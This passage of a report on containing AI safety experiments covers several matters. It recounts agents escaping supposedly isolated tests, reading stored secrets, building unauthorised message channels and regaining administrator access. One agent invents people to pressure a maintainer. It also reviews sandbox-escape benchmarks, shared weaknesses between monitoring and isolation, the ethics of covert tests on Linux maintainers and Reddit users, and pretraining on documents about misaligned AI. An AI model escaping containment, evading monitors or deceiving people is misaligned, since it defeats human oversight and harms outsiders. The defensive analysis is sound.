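- Before testing, leaders should have staff work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. In the mock company, this exercise would at least prompt someone to ask where the payment tool came from.
- Agents should have few permissions, and credentials that expire soon and that staff can cancel quickly. OpenAI's agents had a credential that many runs shared.
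- Staff should test the emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- The organisation should fix the weaknesses it finds and use the lessons of incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

The shutdown test is the most valuable addition, because Anthropic asks for a monitor that ends the run but does not ask partners to rehearse a shutdown. Shutdowns can be slow. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs more than five hours after OpenAI's alert. OpenAI reported on 23 July that all work with the research model's family had ended, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It has since begun building tools to halt evaluations company-wide by type of work, agent or task.

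The guidance also advises against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. Anthropic's practices are consistent with this because the written scope is one of several measures. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which issues the government's cyber security advice, had already recommended in July that organisations use overlapping layers of control and regular adversarial testing. It also recommended validating outside tools before using them, a precaution that would apply to both OpenAI's package service and the environments that Irregular supplied.

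### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a team completes 1,000 runs and sees no escape. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of an escape, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the team can exclude higher rates with 95% confidence. For any large number n of runs without an escape, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

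A thousand runs without an escape rule out, with 95% confidence, only escape rates above 0.3% per run. At exactly that rate, the next thousand runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one escape. To be 95% confident that a series of 10,000 runs had at most a 1% chance of an escape, a team would first need about three million clean runs, which no team is going to do for each new model.

A test of ordinary size could easily miss the problem. In 2026, Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At this rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would contain no affected runs about 96% of the time, and a team would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

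These calculations assume that runs are independent, and Anthropic's were not. Four of the six affected runs were part of the same exercise and affected the same company. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or one in 47,000. Neither count is clearly right. If runs come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, 1,000 clean runs count as only 100 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. Agents that leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, can make far more than ten runs dependent on each other.

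An average also hides differences between environments. UK AISI reported that ten of the 122 runs in its July test led to unsanctioned actions, a rate of about 8%, or some 1,900 times Anthropic's. The figures are not directly comparable, because the institute gave every agent an internet connection and counted a somewhat wider range of misconduct. But a team could not have predicted either rate from the other, and a clean record on easy tasks in a sealed network is weak evidence of how agents will behave on a hard task with an open network.

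The rule of 3/n also assumes that the team detects every escape. Anthropic's first search missed its earliest known incident, which dates from January. If a monitor catches only half of all escapes, the upper limit on the escape rate after 1,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 0.6%. If the monitor cannot detect some kind of escape, no number of runs gives an upper limit for that kind.

The model also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a sandbox that contained Sol through thousands of runs might fail on its first run with Astra. Developers also test many intermediate versions during training, and Anthropic's three July incidents involved three different models. A clean record with an older model is still a useful check for gross mistakes, but the upper limit it sets does not carry over to the new model.

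### Layers with a shared cause

Developers respond to doubts about one barrier by adding others. If an environment has three barriers that each fail in one run out of 100, and they fail independently, all three will fail together on average in one run out of a million.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that defeats all three layers at once raises the probability of complete failure to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001001. That is about a thousand times higher than without the shared cause, which now accounts for nearly all the risk. If the team then makes every layer ten times more reliable, the independent part falls to one in a billion, but the total barely changes unless the work also removes the shared cause.

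OpenAI's package service was a shared cause of this kind, since agents could use it to get past the network boundary whatever happened to their containers. In Anthropic's case, the shared cause was both companies' mistaken belief that the machines were offline, which a network diagram would not have shown. Because of that belief, nobody tested the connection, the prompt told the models they had no internet access, and nobody watched for traffic to real companies.

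OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several independent controls. Its two new layers of network isolation will be independent only if they fail for different reasons. If one team configures both from the same template, or both rely on the same supporting service, a single error can open both. Monitoring and isolation can also share a weakness. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool, so agents that had broken through isolation were well placed to attack monitoring. A team can look for such links by switching off one layer in a harmless trial and checking that the others still hold.

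The arithmetic also assumes that failures are random, but a capable agent searches for the weakest point and may keep trying for hours. A wrong setting stays wrong from run to run until somebody corrects it, so every run in that environment is exposed. This makes the failure more damaging but also easier to find and remove, because one good inspection can eliminate it from all the runs.

### Testing a sandbox with the model it must hold

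Testing a sandbox by asking a capable model to break out of it is hazardous. The attempt is safe if the sandbox is sound, but the team is running the test because it does not know whether it is. A second sandbox around the first helps only if the second one holds, and testing that one the same way would require a third, and so on.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) states the general requirement that an evaluation environment be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is thoroughly checked encryption software and the test runs on an ordinary computer, an agent may find it easier to break out of the test than to solve it. When the target is the sandbox itself, the environment around it must be more secure than the sandbox.

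Marchand and colleagues, from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether AI agents can escape a container. The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine. The researchers deliberately give the container a known weakness and place a secret file in the virtual machine, outside the container. Reading the file proves that the agent has escaped the container, but the agent is still inside the virtual machine and cut off from the computer that runs the test. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents SandboxEscapeBench as the first benchmark to measure the ability to escape systematically.

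The benchmark has 18 tasks at five levels of difficulty. In the original trials, Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of runs and a smaller Claude model in 18%. No model succeeded at the two hardest levels, but each attempted each task only five times, so a success rate as high as about 45% on any of those tasks can't be ruled out. Within two months of publication, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had saturated the benchmark, though with a computing budget 40 times as large, so the test no longer distinguished between the strongest models.

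The nested design has other limits, which its builders acknowledge. During development, models reached the secret file in four ways the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default settings in the outer virtual machine, which was supposed to have no known weaknesses. The researchers closed these paths and checked records of successful escapes for others. All 18 tasks use publicly known flaws, so a sandbox with none of them could still be breached through a new one, as OpenAI's package service was. The benchmark also excludes escapes from the virtual machine itself and attempts to persuade staff.

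The agents in this test also had an internet connection, although they had no search tools. The outer layer protected the evaluators' own computer, but an agent could have reached outsiders over the internet without escaping. Anthropic's practices prevent this by requiring the escape attempt to take place offline. Without that change, the nested design would protect the team using it better than it protected outsiders.

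The regress can stop at a layer that a team can verify without a capable attacker. An escape test needs no live services, so the outermost barrier can be very simple. For example, a person can confirm by looking that the test machines have no radio and only one cable. Most tests need that cable because the model runs on other computers and has to exchange text with the sandbox. Examining this one narrow connection is far less work than checking a package service that fetches software from the internet. The computers at the other end of the cable are also part of the barrier, so somebody has to inspect them too.

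## Consent and authority when real institutions are tested

AI oversight depends partly on people, such as the clerk who approves payments, the official who issues a licence or the volunteer who checks a stranger's code. Researchers can't put these people in a sandbox as they can a model and its tools, yet testing governance means testing them. They have other work to do, they remember how researchers treated them, and outsiders rely on their decisions while the test is running.

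Three University of Minnesota researchers wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because the people they were testing would then have been "on the lookout". Models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, but a team can deceive a model without asking anyone, whereas people are entitled to some say in what others do to them.

Arguments about tests of real institutions often confuse consent, authority and harmlessness. Consent means that the people affected by a test have agreed to it, knowing what it involves. Authority means that someone entitled to permit the test has done so. A test is harmless if nothing bad comes of it. In the mock company, the clerk might consent to a test that uses the firm's real bank account, but the clerk has no authority to put that account at risk. The owner does have authority, and might order a surprise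 test of the clerk without the clerk's consent. A stranger who emails a fake invoice, and stops when the clerk rejects it, has neither consent nor authority but does almost no harm.

### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to a public list, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers patches that fixed small bugs but would also have introduced security weaknesses. They sent them under two false names, without first seeking permission from the maintainers or an ethics committee.

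Wu and Lu (2020) describe their safeguards in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They kept each flawed patch under five lines to save reviewers' time. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one.

Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) investigated the incident for the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board and found, in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. The researchers' plan to step in if a maintainer approved a bad patch was therefore never tested. One patch did enter the kernel's repository, but it was valid, because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. Users were unharmed because of good reviewing and, in that one case, the researchers'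 mistake. But the experiment wasted reviewers' effort. One reviewer took the sender for a beginner and explained how to correct the patch, and the researchers ignored the advice.

The anger peaked in April 2021, when the same group sent poor patches from another project and maintainers took them for a second experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting work from the university, and 85 developers helped to re-examine 435 earlier contributions. They found 349 correct and 39 that needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (University of Minnesota, 2021) describes the April patches as poor but sent in good faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked on the mailing list whether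 the community owed the university an apology too.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

An experiment at the University of Zurich went further by trying to change people's opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI-run accounts to argue with members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 of the marks that members award when an argument changes their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

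Some comments used personal details, such as age and politics, that another model had inferred from a member's earlier posts. Others used invented identities. A moderator complained in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that accounts had claimed to be a black man and a survivor of sexual assault. According to iAfrica, the researchers told the models that members had given informed consent, which was false.

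The main safeguard was the university's ethics committee, which couldn't stop the study. It warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* said its decisions were "not legally binding". Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed the recommendations.

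The moderators learned of the study only after it had ended. They asked the university to block publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The ethics committee told Swissinfo that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

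The university considered the risks minimal. This judgment is hard to check, because members who changed their minds didn't know that a machine had persuaded them. Even if the university was right, low risk doesn't remove the need for consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so participants must know the risks, even low ones.

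### Fictitious companies and radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has also deceived officials without their consent, but drew a much milder reaction. It targeted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that share the NRC's power to license radioactive materials. In 2007 a congressional subcommittee asked GAO to test covertly whether the NRC had fixed weaknesses in its licensing.

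In a later test, reported in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies, each with a rented, empty office. The checks worked in two cases, but the third company obtained a licence. Sellers then agreed to supply it with more radioactive material than the licence allowed, in a quantity considered attractive for a "dirty bomb", which scatters such material with ordinary explosives. The check on licences at the point of sale failed because the rules did not require sellers to confirm this class of licence with a regulator.

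GAO stopped there and bought nothing. The NRC emphasises in its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* that the public was never at risk. GAO investigators went further in a test made public in 2022, when they paid two sellers and took delivery, as Federal Times' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* describes. The NRC accepted that GAO had kept control throughout, reminded licence holders to verify licences before any transfer, and pointed to rule changes already under way.

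None of the officials or sellers had consented. But the investigators had authority from the legislature that created the regulator, and they kept the material away from people who might misuse it.

### The courthouse in Iowa

A tester's authority is less useful when the people who respond to an alarm don't recognise it. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) states that the job included physical break-in tests at five locations. The two testers had written authorisation, their main protection if somebody caught them.

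Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, officers found two security testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, in the Dallas County Courthouse. Diaz (2026) reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers told them they were free to go. The sheriff's office arrested them anyway. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespassing in October and dropped it before trial, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*.

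It was unclear whether Coalfire's client, a state body, could authorize a test of a building that belonged to the county. The client also disputed whether the test's scope included forced entry. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch's announcement that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry.

The testers sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026 they settled for $600,000, and the settlement is not confidential. De Mercurio and Wynn believe it confirms that their work was authorised. It does suggest that the county did not want to defend the arrests at trial, but because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether a state body could permit a break-in at a county's building.

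| Case | Consent of those affected | Authority | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | No | No | Yes for users, but reviewers lost time |
| Reddit | No | No, and the forum's rules forbade it | Disputed |
| GAO | No | Yes, from Congress | Yes, as far as public safety goes |
| Iowa | The state courts agreed, the county did not | Disputed | Yes for the public, but police arrested the testers |

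### What ethics committees cover

A research ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board, examines research on people before it begins. US federal rules define a human subject as, roughly, a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. Projects outside this definition may need no review, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *IRB Review Requirements* explains.

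Studies of organisations often avoid human-subjects review because a human subject is defined as someone "about whom" researchers obtain information. A team testing whether a finance office catches split invoices can claim to be gathering information about the office, and treat the clerk who receives the invoices as part of it. Wu and Lu similarly argued that they had studied a process and collected no personal information. They did not ask their university's review board until December 2020, when it agreed with them.

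That reading is weak, because the researchers had written to particular people under false names and studied their replies. The IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee (2021), whose conference had accepted the paper, later found that the board had received too few details about the experiment. The committee's members could not agree whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. A kernel developer commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) suspected a financial motive, since a different answer might have obliged the university to repay a federal grant.

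Many organisations have no duty to consult an ethics committee. The federal rules apply to research the government funds, so a company testing its own reviewers can usually proceed without one. The rules define research as work that seeks general knowledge, so they may not cover an audit such as GAO's, which aims to correct one agency. A committee used to medical trials may also know little about software.

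Conferences have begun to fill the gap. The IEEE committee announced a standing ethics review for its 2022 meeting that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board had approved it. From 2026 the USENIX Security Symposium requires every submission to analyse the effects on all stakeholders, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. But conference reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over, so they can't protect the people it involved, though they can deter later teams. They also have no power over a company that doesn't want to publish.

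### The Menlo Report

The standard that the IEEE committee applied was the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on research with people, to computing. It has four principles:

- Respect for persons: people should decide for themselves whether to take part, which normally requires informed consent.
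- Beneficence: researchers should reduce probable harm, increase probable benefit and weigh one against the other.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The report's most useful addition is that people whom a study could harm may have a right to autonomy even if they are "not the direct subjects of research." Researchers therefore don't need to settle whether a clerk or a maintainer is technically a subject, because the test affects that person either way.

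The committee found against the Linux study on consent and the balance of risks and benefits. The study also does badly on justice, since volunteers supplied the labour and the researchers stood to gain a publication. GAO's tests do badly on consent but well on law and public interest. When principles conflict in this way, a researcher still has to decide which should take priority.

### Whether a serious weakness justifies deception

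A defender of covert testing would say that deception is permissible when a weakness is serious, only a surprise test can reveal it, and the tester prevents any harm. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) applies rival moral theories to dilemmas of this kind in security research. Someone who judges acts only by their results could accept the defender's conclusion if the expected gain is large enough, but someone who thinks people have a right not to be deceived would need more than a good result.

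The seriousness of the threat doesn't distinguish the Linux study from GAO's tests. A hostile change to the kernel could expose millions of computers, and a dirty bomb could contaminate part of a city.

GAO's test needed surprise more than Wu and Lu's did. Maintainers had already told Wu and Lu that they knew patches could introduce bugs, so a study needed to measure how often reviewers missed such patches to add something new. Three flawed patches were too few for that. With three attempts and no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The IEEE committee thought that an experiment on a simulated project would have had equal or better scientific value. This may be a little optimistic, because the volunteers would have known about the study, but a simulation could at least have included hundreds of patches. GAO wanted to know whether particular officials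 and sellers would follow their rules on an ordinary day, which it could not have learned from a simulation.

The Zurich case is a closer call. Moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. A copy can't show whether real members change their minds, but the researchers could have recruited people who consented to persuasion attempts by an undisclosed mixture of humans and machines.

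Harm is harder to prevent than the argument assumes, because researchers guard only against the harms they have thought of. Wu and Lu took care to keep a bug from reaching users, but they guarded much less well against the loss of trust that followed.

The argument's largest gap is that it lets the tester decide, and most researchers think their subject is important. The Zurich team called it "crucial" to run the study even if that meant breaking the forum's rules. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement on the AI Incident Database, said it was a mistake to think that good intentions excuse researchers from their duties to participants. If good intentions were enough, anyone could probe any institution, and its staff would have no way to tell a researcher from an attacker.

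Some LWN readers thought the outrage over the Linux study was excessive. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click on them. Another replied that somebody senior approves those exercises and that staff have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. A third, one of the first to complain about the paper, wrote that research without consent needs close oversight by an independent committee. The argument for deception is therefore much stronger if somebody who is independent of the tester and has the authority to decide agrees that the other conditions hold. GAO came close to meeting this requirement, and the Linux and Reddit studies did not.

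### Lost trust, unpaid labour and no way out

Even when no damage reaches the public, deceived reviewers can still complain, most simply about their lost time. Tesio (2021) thanked the Minnesota researchers on the kernel mailing list for a valuable discovery and suggested that corporations were angry at losing time and money. Tarreau (2021), a maintainer, answered that individuals review patches in the evening in their spare time. Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time and had found no better way. One LWN reader proposed paying the reviewers afterwards, which would compensate them without giving them a choice about taking part. The complaint about time has less force inside a company, which already pays for its clerks' hours.

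Lost trust is a greater burden. About 80% of the contributions that developers re-examined after the Linux affair were correct, so most of that work went into clearing honest patches. After the Zurich study, Reddit promised more checks that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Ordinary members will have to put up with those checks.

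Informing a few senior people beforehand would reduce both problems. They can confirm to colleagues that the test is genuine, keep a flawed patch out of any release, and stop the test. This works fairly well in a company, provided the informed managers are not being tested themselves. It works less well with volunteers, because a senior maintainer is not their employer and can't agree on their behalf. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers who experiment on developers to get each developer's explicit agreement. The guidelines add that developers have consented to receive good-faith patches, not deliberately flawed ones.

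The Iowa arrests suggest that the informed group should also include whoever controls the building or system and whoever would answer the alarm. In a test of an AI company's oversight, that could mean informing the cloud provider's security staff as well as the company's own managers.

People also can't withdraw from a study they don't know about. Debriefing, or explaining the study to them afterwards, lets them object and ask the team to discard their data. Minnesota didn't begin asking the maintainers for consent to identify their emails until April 2021, eight months after the patches, and the IEEE committee counted the lack of debriefing against the study. Debriefing helps less when Reddit members have already changed an opinion. They can have their data deleted, but may not be able to recover their earlier view or work out how much of the new one came from a false life story.

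The last safeguard is to stop before the test has any effect, though this usually limits the evidence. GAO stopped short of buying in its 2016 test, so it showed that sellers were ready to deliver but not that a parcel would arrive. It confirmed that a parcel would arrive only in the later test, when it took delivery. The Zurich researchers could not stop before having an effect, because the effect they were measuring was people changing their minds.

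Stopping in time also depends on who carries out the deception. GAO's investigators could stop at any moment, but an AI agent may carry on. During UK AISI's July test, one agent invented people to press an open-source maintainer, which nobody had planned for. A team that wants to know how real reviewers handle an agent's work can record the agent's messages in a closed simulation and have a person send a selection of them. That person decides whether each message goes out, but the agent can't adapt to the replies, so the test may understate how persuasive it is.

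## What outlasts the experiment

Stopping a run ends the agent's actions, but what the run produced can still have effects, even if the run was perfectly isolated. Suppose the team behind the mock company shuts down its agent after the split invoice and later reuses the server for a new model. If the first agent saved a note on how it got past the approval rule, the second may find it. If the team was training the first model and rewarded it for getting the money through, that model may do the same elsewhere. Once the team publishes its results, other people can copy the trick, and developers may use the paper as training text for later models.

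### Trained models

Training, unlike evaluation alone, changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Anything the model learns by accident therefore remains after the team dismantles the test environment. Reinforcement learning makes such accidents likely because it strengthens whatever the model did on the way to a reward, including behaviour no one intended.

In May and June, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, while agents could exchange messages through the package service without permission. OpenAI later explained that rebuilding the service in early July cleared the messages only as a side effect. Two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents running on the research model created a new message board there in a different form.

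OpenAI then reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, but OpenAI believes the habit first arose because it also trains models to cooperate through an official tool. Without a comparison model that had the same training but no accidental channel, no one can say how much the channel contributed.

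By 23 July OpenAI had locked the weights of the whole model family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of any models built from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the intrusion, remained commercially available with its safeguards on.

The case for destroying such a model rather than locking it away is that someone could steal the file or a later manager could unlock it. OpenAI's research systems were not secure in July, when agents read hundreds of its stored secrets. Deletion would remove both risks if it reached every copy, which is hard to guarantee. OpenAI found one more version of the family still in use on 29 July, and a forgotten file on a disk is harder to notice than a running program. Deletion also doesn't undo what other models have learned from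 the original. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, and OpenAI now plans alignment evaluations even for models used only to train others this way.

The case for keeping the model is that investigators can use it to answer questions they can't answer from the records. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also needed the weights of its internal research model to run the replays that undercut the company's early optimism about that model.

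These benefits depend on somebody having access. METR and Redwood Research could not query OpenAI's research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So during that investigation, OpenAI took on the risk of keeping the model but got little of the benefit. It would be better to keep such a model offline, let named investigators use it there, and set a date for deciding whether to delete it. A team that deliberately makes a model worse, as Anthropic did in its reward-hacking study, can set that date before training begins.

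### Left-over material

OpenAI gave every run its own container, but the runs shared a package service that kept data after each one ended. OpenAI found that on 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, recovered material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. A new container therefore doesn't isolate a run from earlier ones if it connects to anything that stores data between runs.

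The safest remedy is to give each run its own copy of every service and destroy the copy afterwards. Where that costs too much, the team can rebuild the shared service from a trusted copy between series of runs. The team should also cancel every credential that an agent could have read, even if there is no sign that an agent used it. Deleting a file doesn't help if an agent has already copied the password in it. The cleanup grows quickly when a team puts it off. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

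Cleaning up too eagerly can destroy evidence. OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its investigation with Hugging Face's if its responders had erased the files that agents had stored outside the company. Before wiping anything, a team should copy such material to storage that no agent can reach.

Leftover material also spoils results. If a new model solves a task using notes from an older one, its score reflects the work of both, and the team will overestimate how much the new model has improved.

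Once material leaves an experiment, the team that ran it can't clean it up alone. The security company HiddenLayer identified two public repositories that the agents had used during the Hugging Face intrusion. It catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510, including tools from the break-in and stolen files whose contents were largely intact. Others may also have made copies, which OpenAI can't recall. UK AISI likewise needed GitHub's help to clean up after its July test.

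### What to publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed their incidents within about a week of discovering them, but they differed in how much they released.

| | First disclosure | Further detail | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July, two days after its alert | Technical report on 26 August, with a timeline and descriptions of the methods | The name of one outside service whose user's account the agents had used |
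| Anthropic | 30 July, six days after finding the first three incidents | Alignment assessment and one lightly redacted transcript | The other transcripts and the names of the organisations |
| UK AISI | 4 August, a week after its alert | Technical report on the same day, listing all 19 actions | In its public summary, the names of the software project and its maintainer |

All three gave much the same reason for publishing, which was to help others learn from what had happened. OpenAI also called its incident a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic said it could not yet release more transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason, since a company that a model entered through a weak password may have other weak passwords.

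The clearest success of openness came when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Without that search, the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into might have taken much longer to find out. Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same.

This benefit came from OpenAI's short first statement, which it published five weeks before its technical report. Anthropic needed to know that agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test, not how to repeat the attack.

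Fuller publication lets outsiders check a developer's interpretation, which may be wrong. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its incidents, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It has since released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. A developer could avoid such mistakes by reporting the events first and explaining the model's motives only after studying them.

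Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Criteria fixed in advance would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing case, provided Anthropic publishes the criteria too.

The case for withholding details is strongest when a report describes a weakness that nobody has fixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives only general descriptions of flaws that the model found in widely used software, because some may still be present in working systems. OpenAI published far more about the flaws in its package service, after reporting them to the software's developer and helping test the fixes.

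Fixing the software flaws that a detailed report describes doesn't remove every danger of publishing it. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of cooperating agents like those in its incident, and no software update will stop people from copying that idea. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Secrecy would therefore probably delay attackers only briefly, though even a brief delay helps organisations that haven't installed the update.

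Developers can avoid most of the conflict between openness and restraint by releasing different details at different times. They can immediately disclose that a failure occurred, which kind of boundary failed and what others should look for in their records. They can withhold the method until the affected parties have fixed the weakness, and the victims' names until the victims agree to be named. But developers would still decide which details count as dangerous, and they have an interest in defining that category broadly.

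### Research text as training data

A published paper may also end up in the training data of later models. A language model first learns by predicting huge quantities of text (pretraining), and developers then adjust its behaviour, for example by rewarding helpful answers (post-training). If much of the text about AI describes systems that deceive people, a model asked to act as an AI assistant may predict that an assistant would deceive, so published warnings about deception could contribute to it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term that Alex Turner used in a 2025 essay.

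Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same kind of text after the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which other models wrote in the style of research papers, news articles and fiction. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations in one set and well in the other.

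The researchers then gave each version 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had based 2,671 of these on articles and similar sources, and had written the artificial documents around those situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

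| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is weak that extra stories of bad AI make a model worse. The stories raised the score by six percentage points on the situations they described and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a result of 51% might reflect guessing as much as an inclination to misbehave.

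Removing text about AI had a larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. This is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI influences models. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines, so we can't tell from this result how much safety research contributes to the effect. Research papers may be too small a part of the web to matter much.

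After post-training, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, against 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some models remained more misaligned after post-training.

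The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written answers is very different from working for hours with real tools. The post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that is now used to train the most capable models and that rewarded OpenAI's agents for improvising. In a separate test, the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly much more broadly.

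The results still favour adding good examples over suppressing research. Good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, even though the web text still contained all the usual discussion of dangerous AI. Developers can add them late in pretraining without starting again, but average performance on seven tests of ability drops by about two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues would also put existing accounts of misalignment into a better context and remove some especially harmful material. For instance, detailed discussion of how monitors read a model's reasoning might help a model work out when somebody is watching it.

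OpenAI is taking a similar combined approach, adding more pretraining material about safe conduct and the limits on what agents may do, and improving its filters for synthetic data that could teach or reinforce misaligned behaviour. Researchers can make filtering easier by labelling their transcripts of misbehaving agents, though this works only if developers respect the labels.

Safety reports can also include examples of AIs behaving well. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident includes real cases of agents that read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Tice and colleagues needed about 7.5 million documents for their effect, so a few such passages in a report may make no measurable difference, but including them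 takes almost no effort.

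## Graded containment and its model in biology

An organism that leaves the laboratory can multiply, so biologists have had to contain their experiments for much longer than AI researchers have. Since the 1970s, biologists have matched the strength of containment to the danger of the experiment. Research teams could grade AI safety experiments in the same way.

### Asilomar and the biosafety levels

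In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They did not know, for example, whether a gut bacterium carrying a virus's genes could cause disease, so in 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off some of this work. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

The meeting's participants recommended two kinds of barrier, both matched to the estimated risk. Physical barriers included safety cabinets, restricted entry and low air pressure, which keeps air from flowing out of the room. Biological barriers were weakened organisms, such as bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The two kinds fail for different reasons, so a weakened bacterium would still die if somebody carried it out on a sleeve. The participants also advised against a few experiments, such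 as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with the containment then available.

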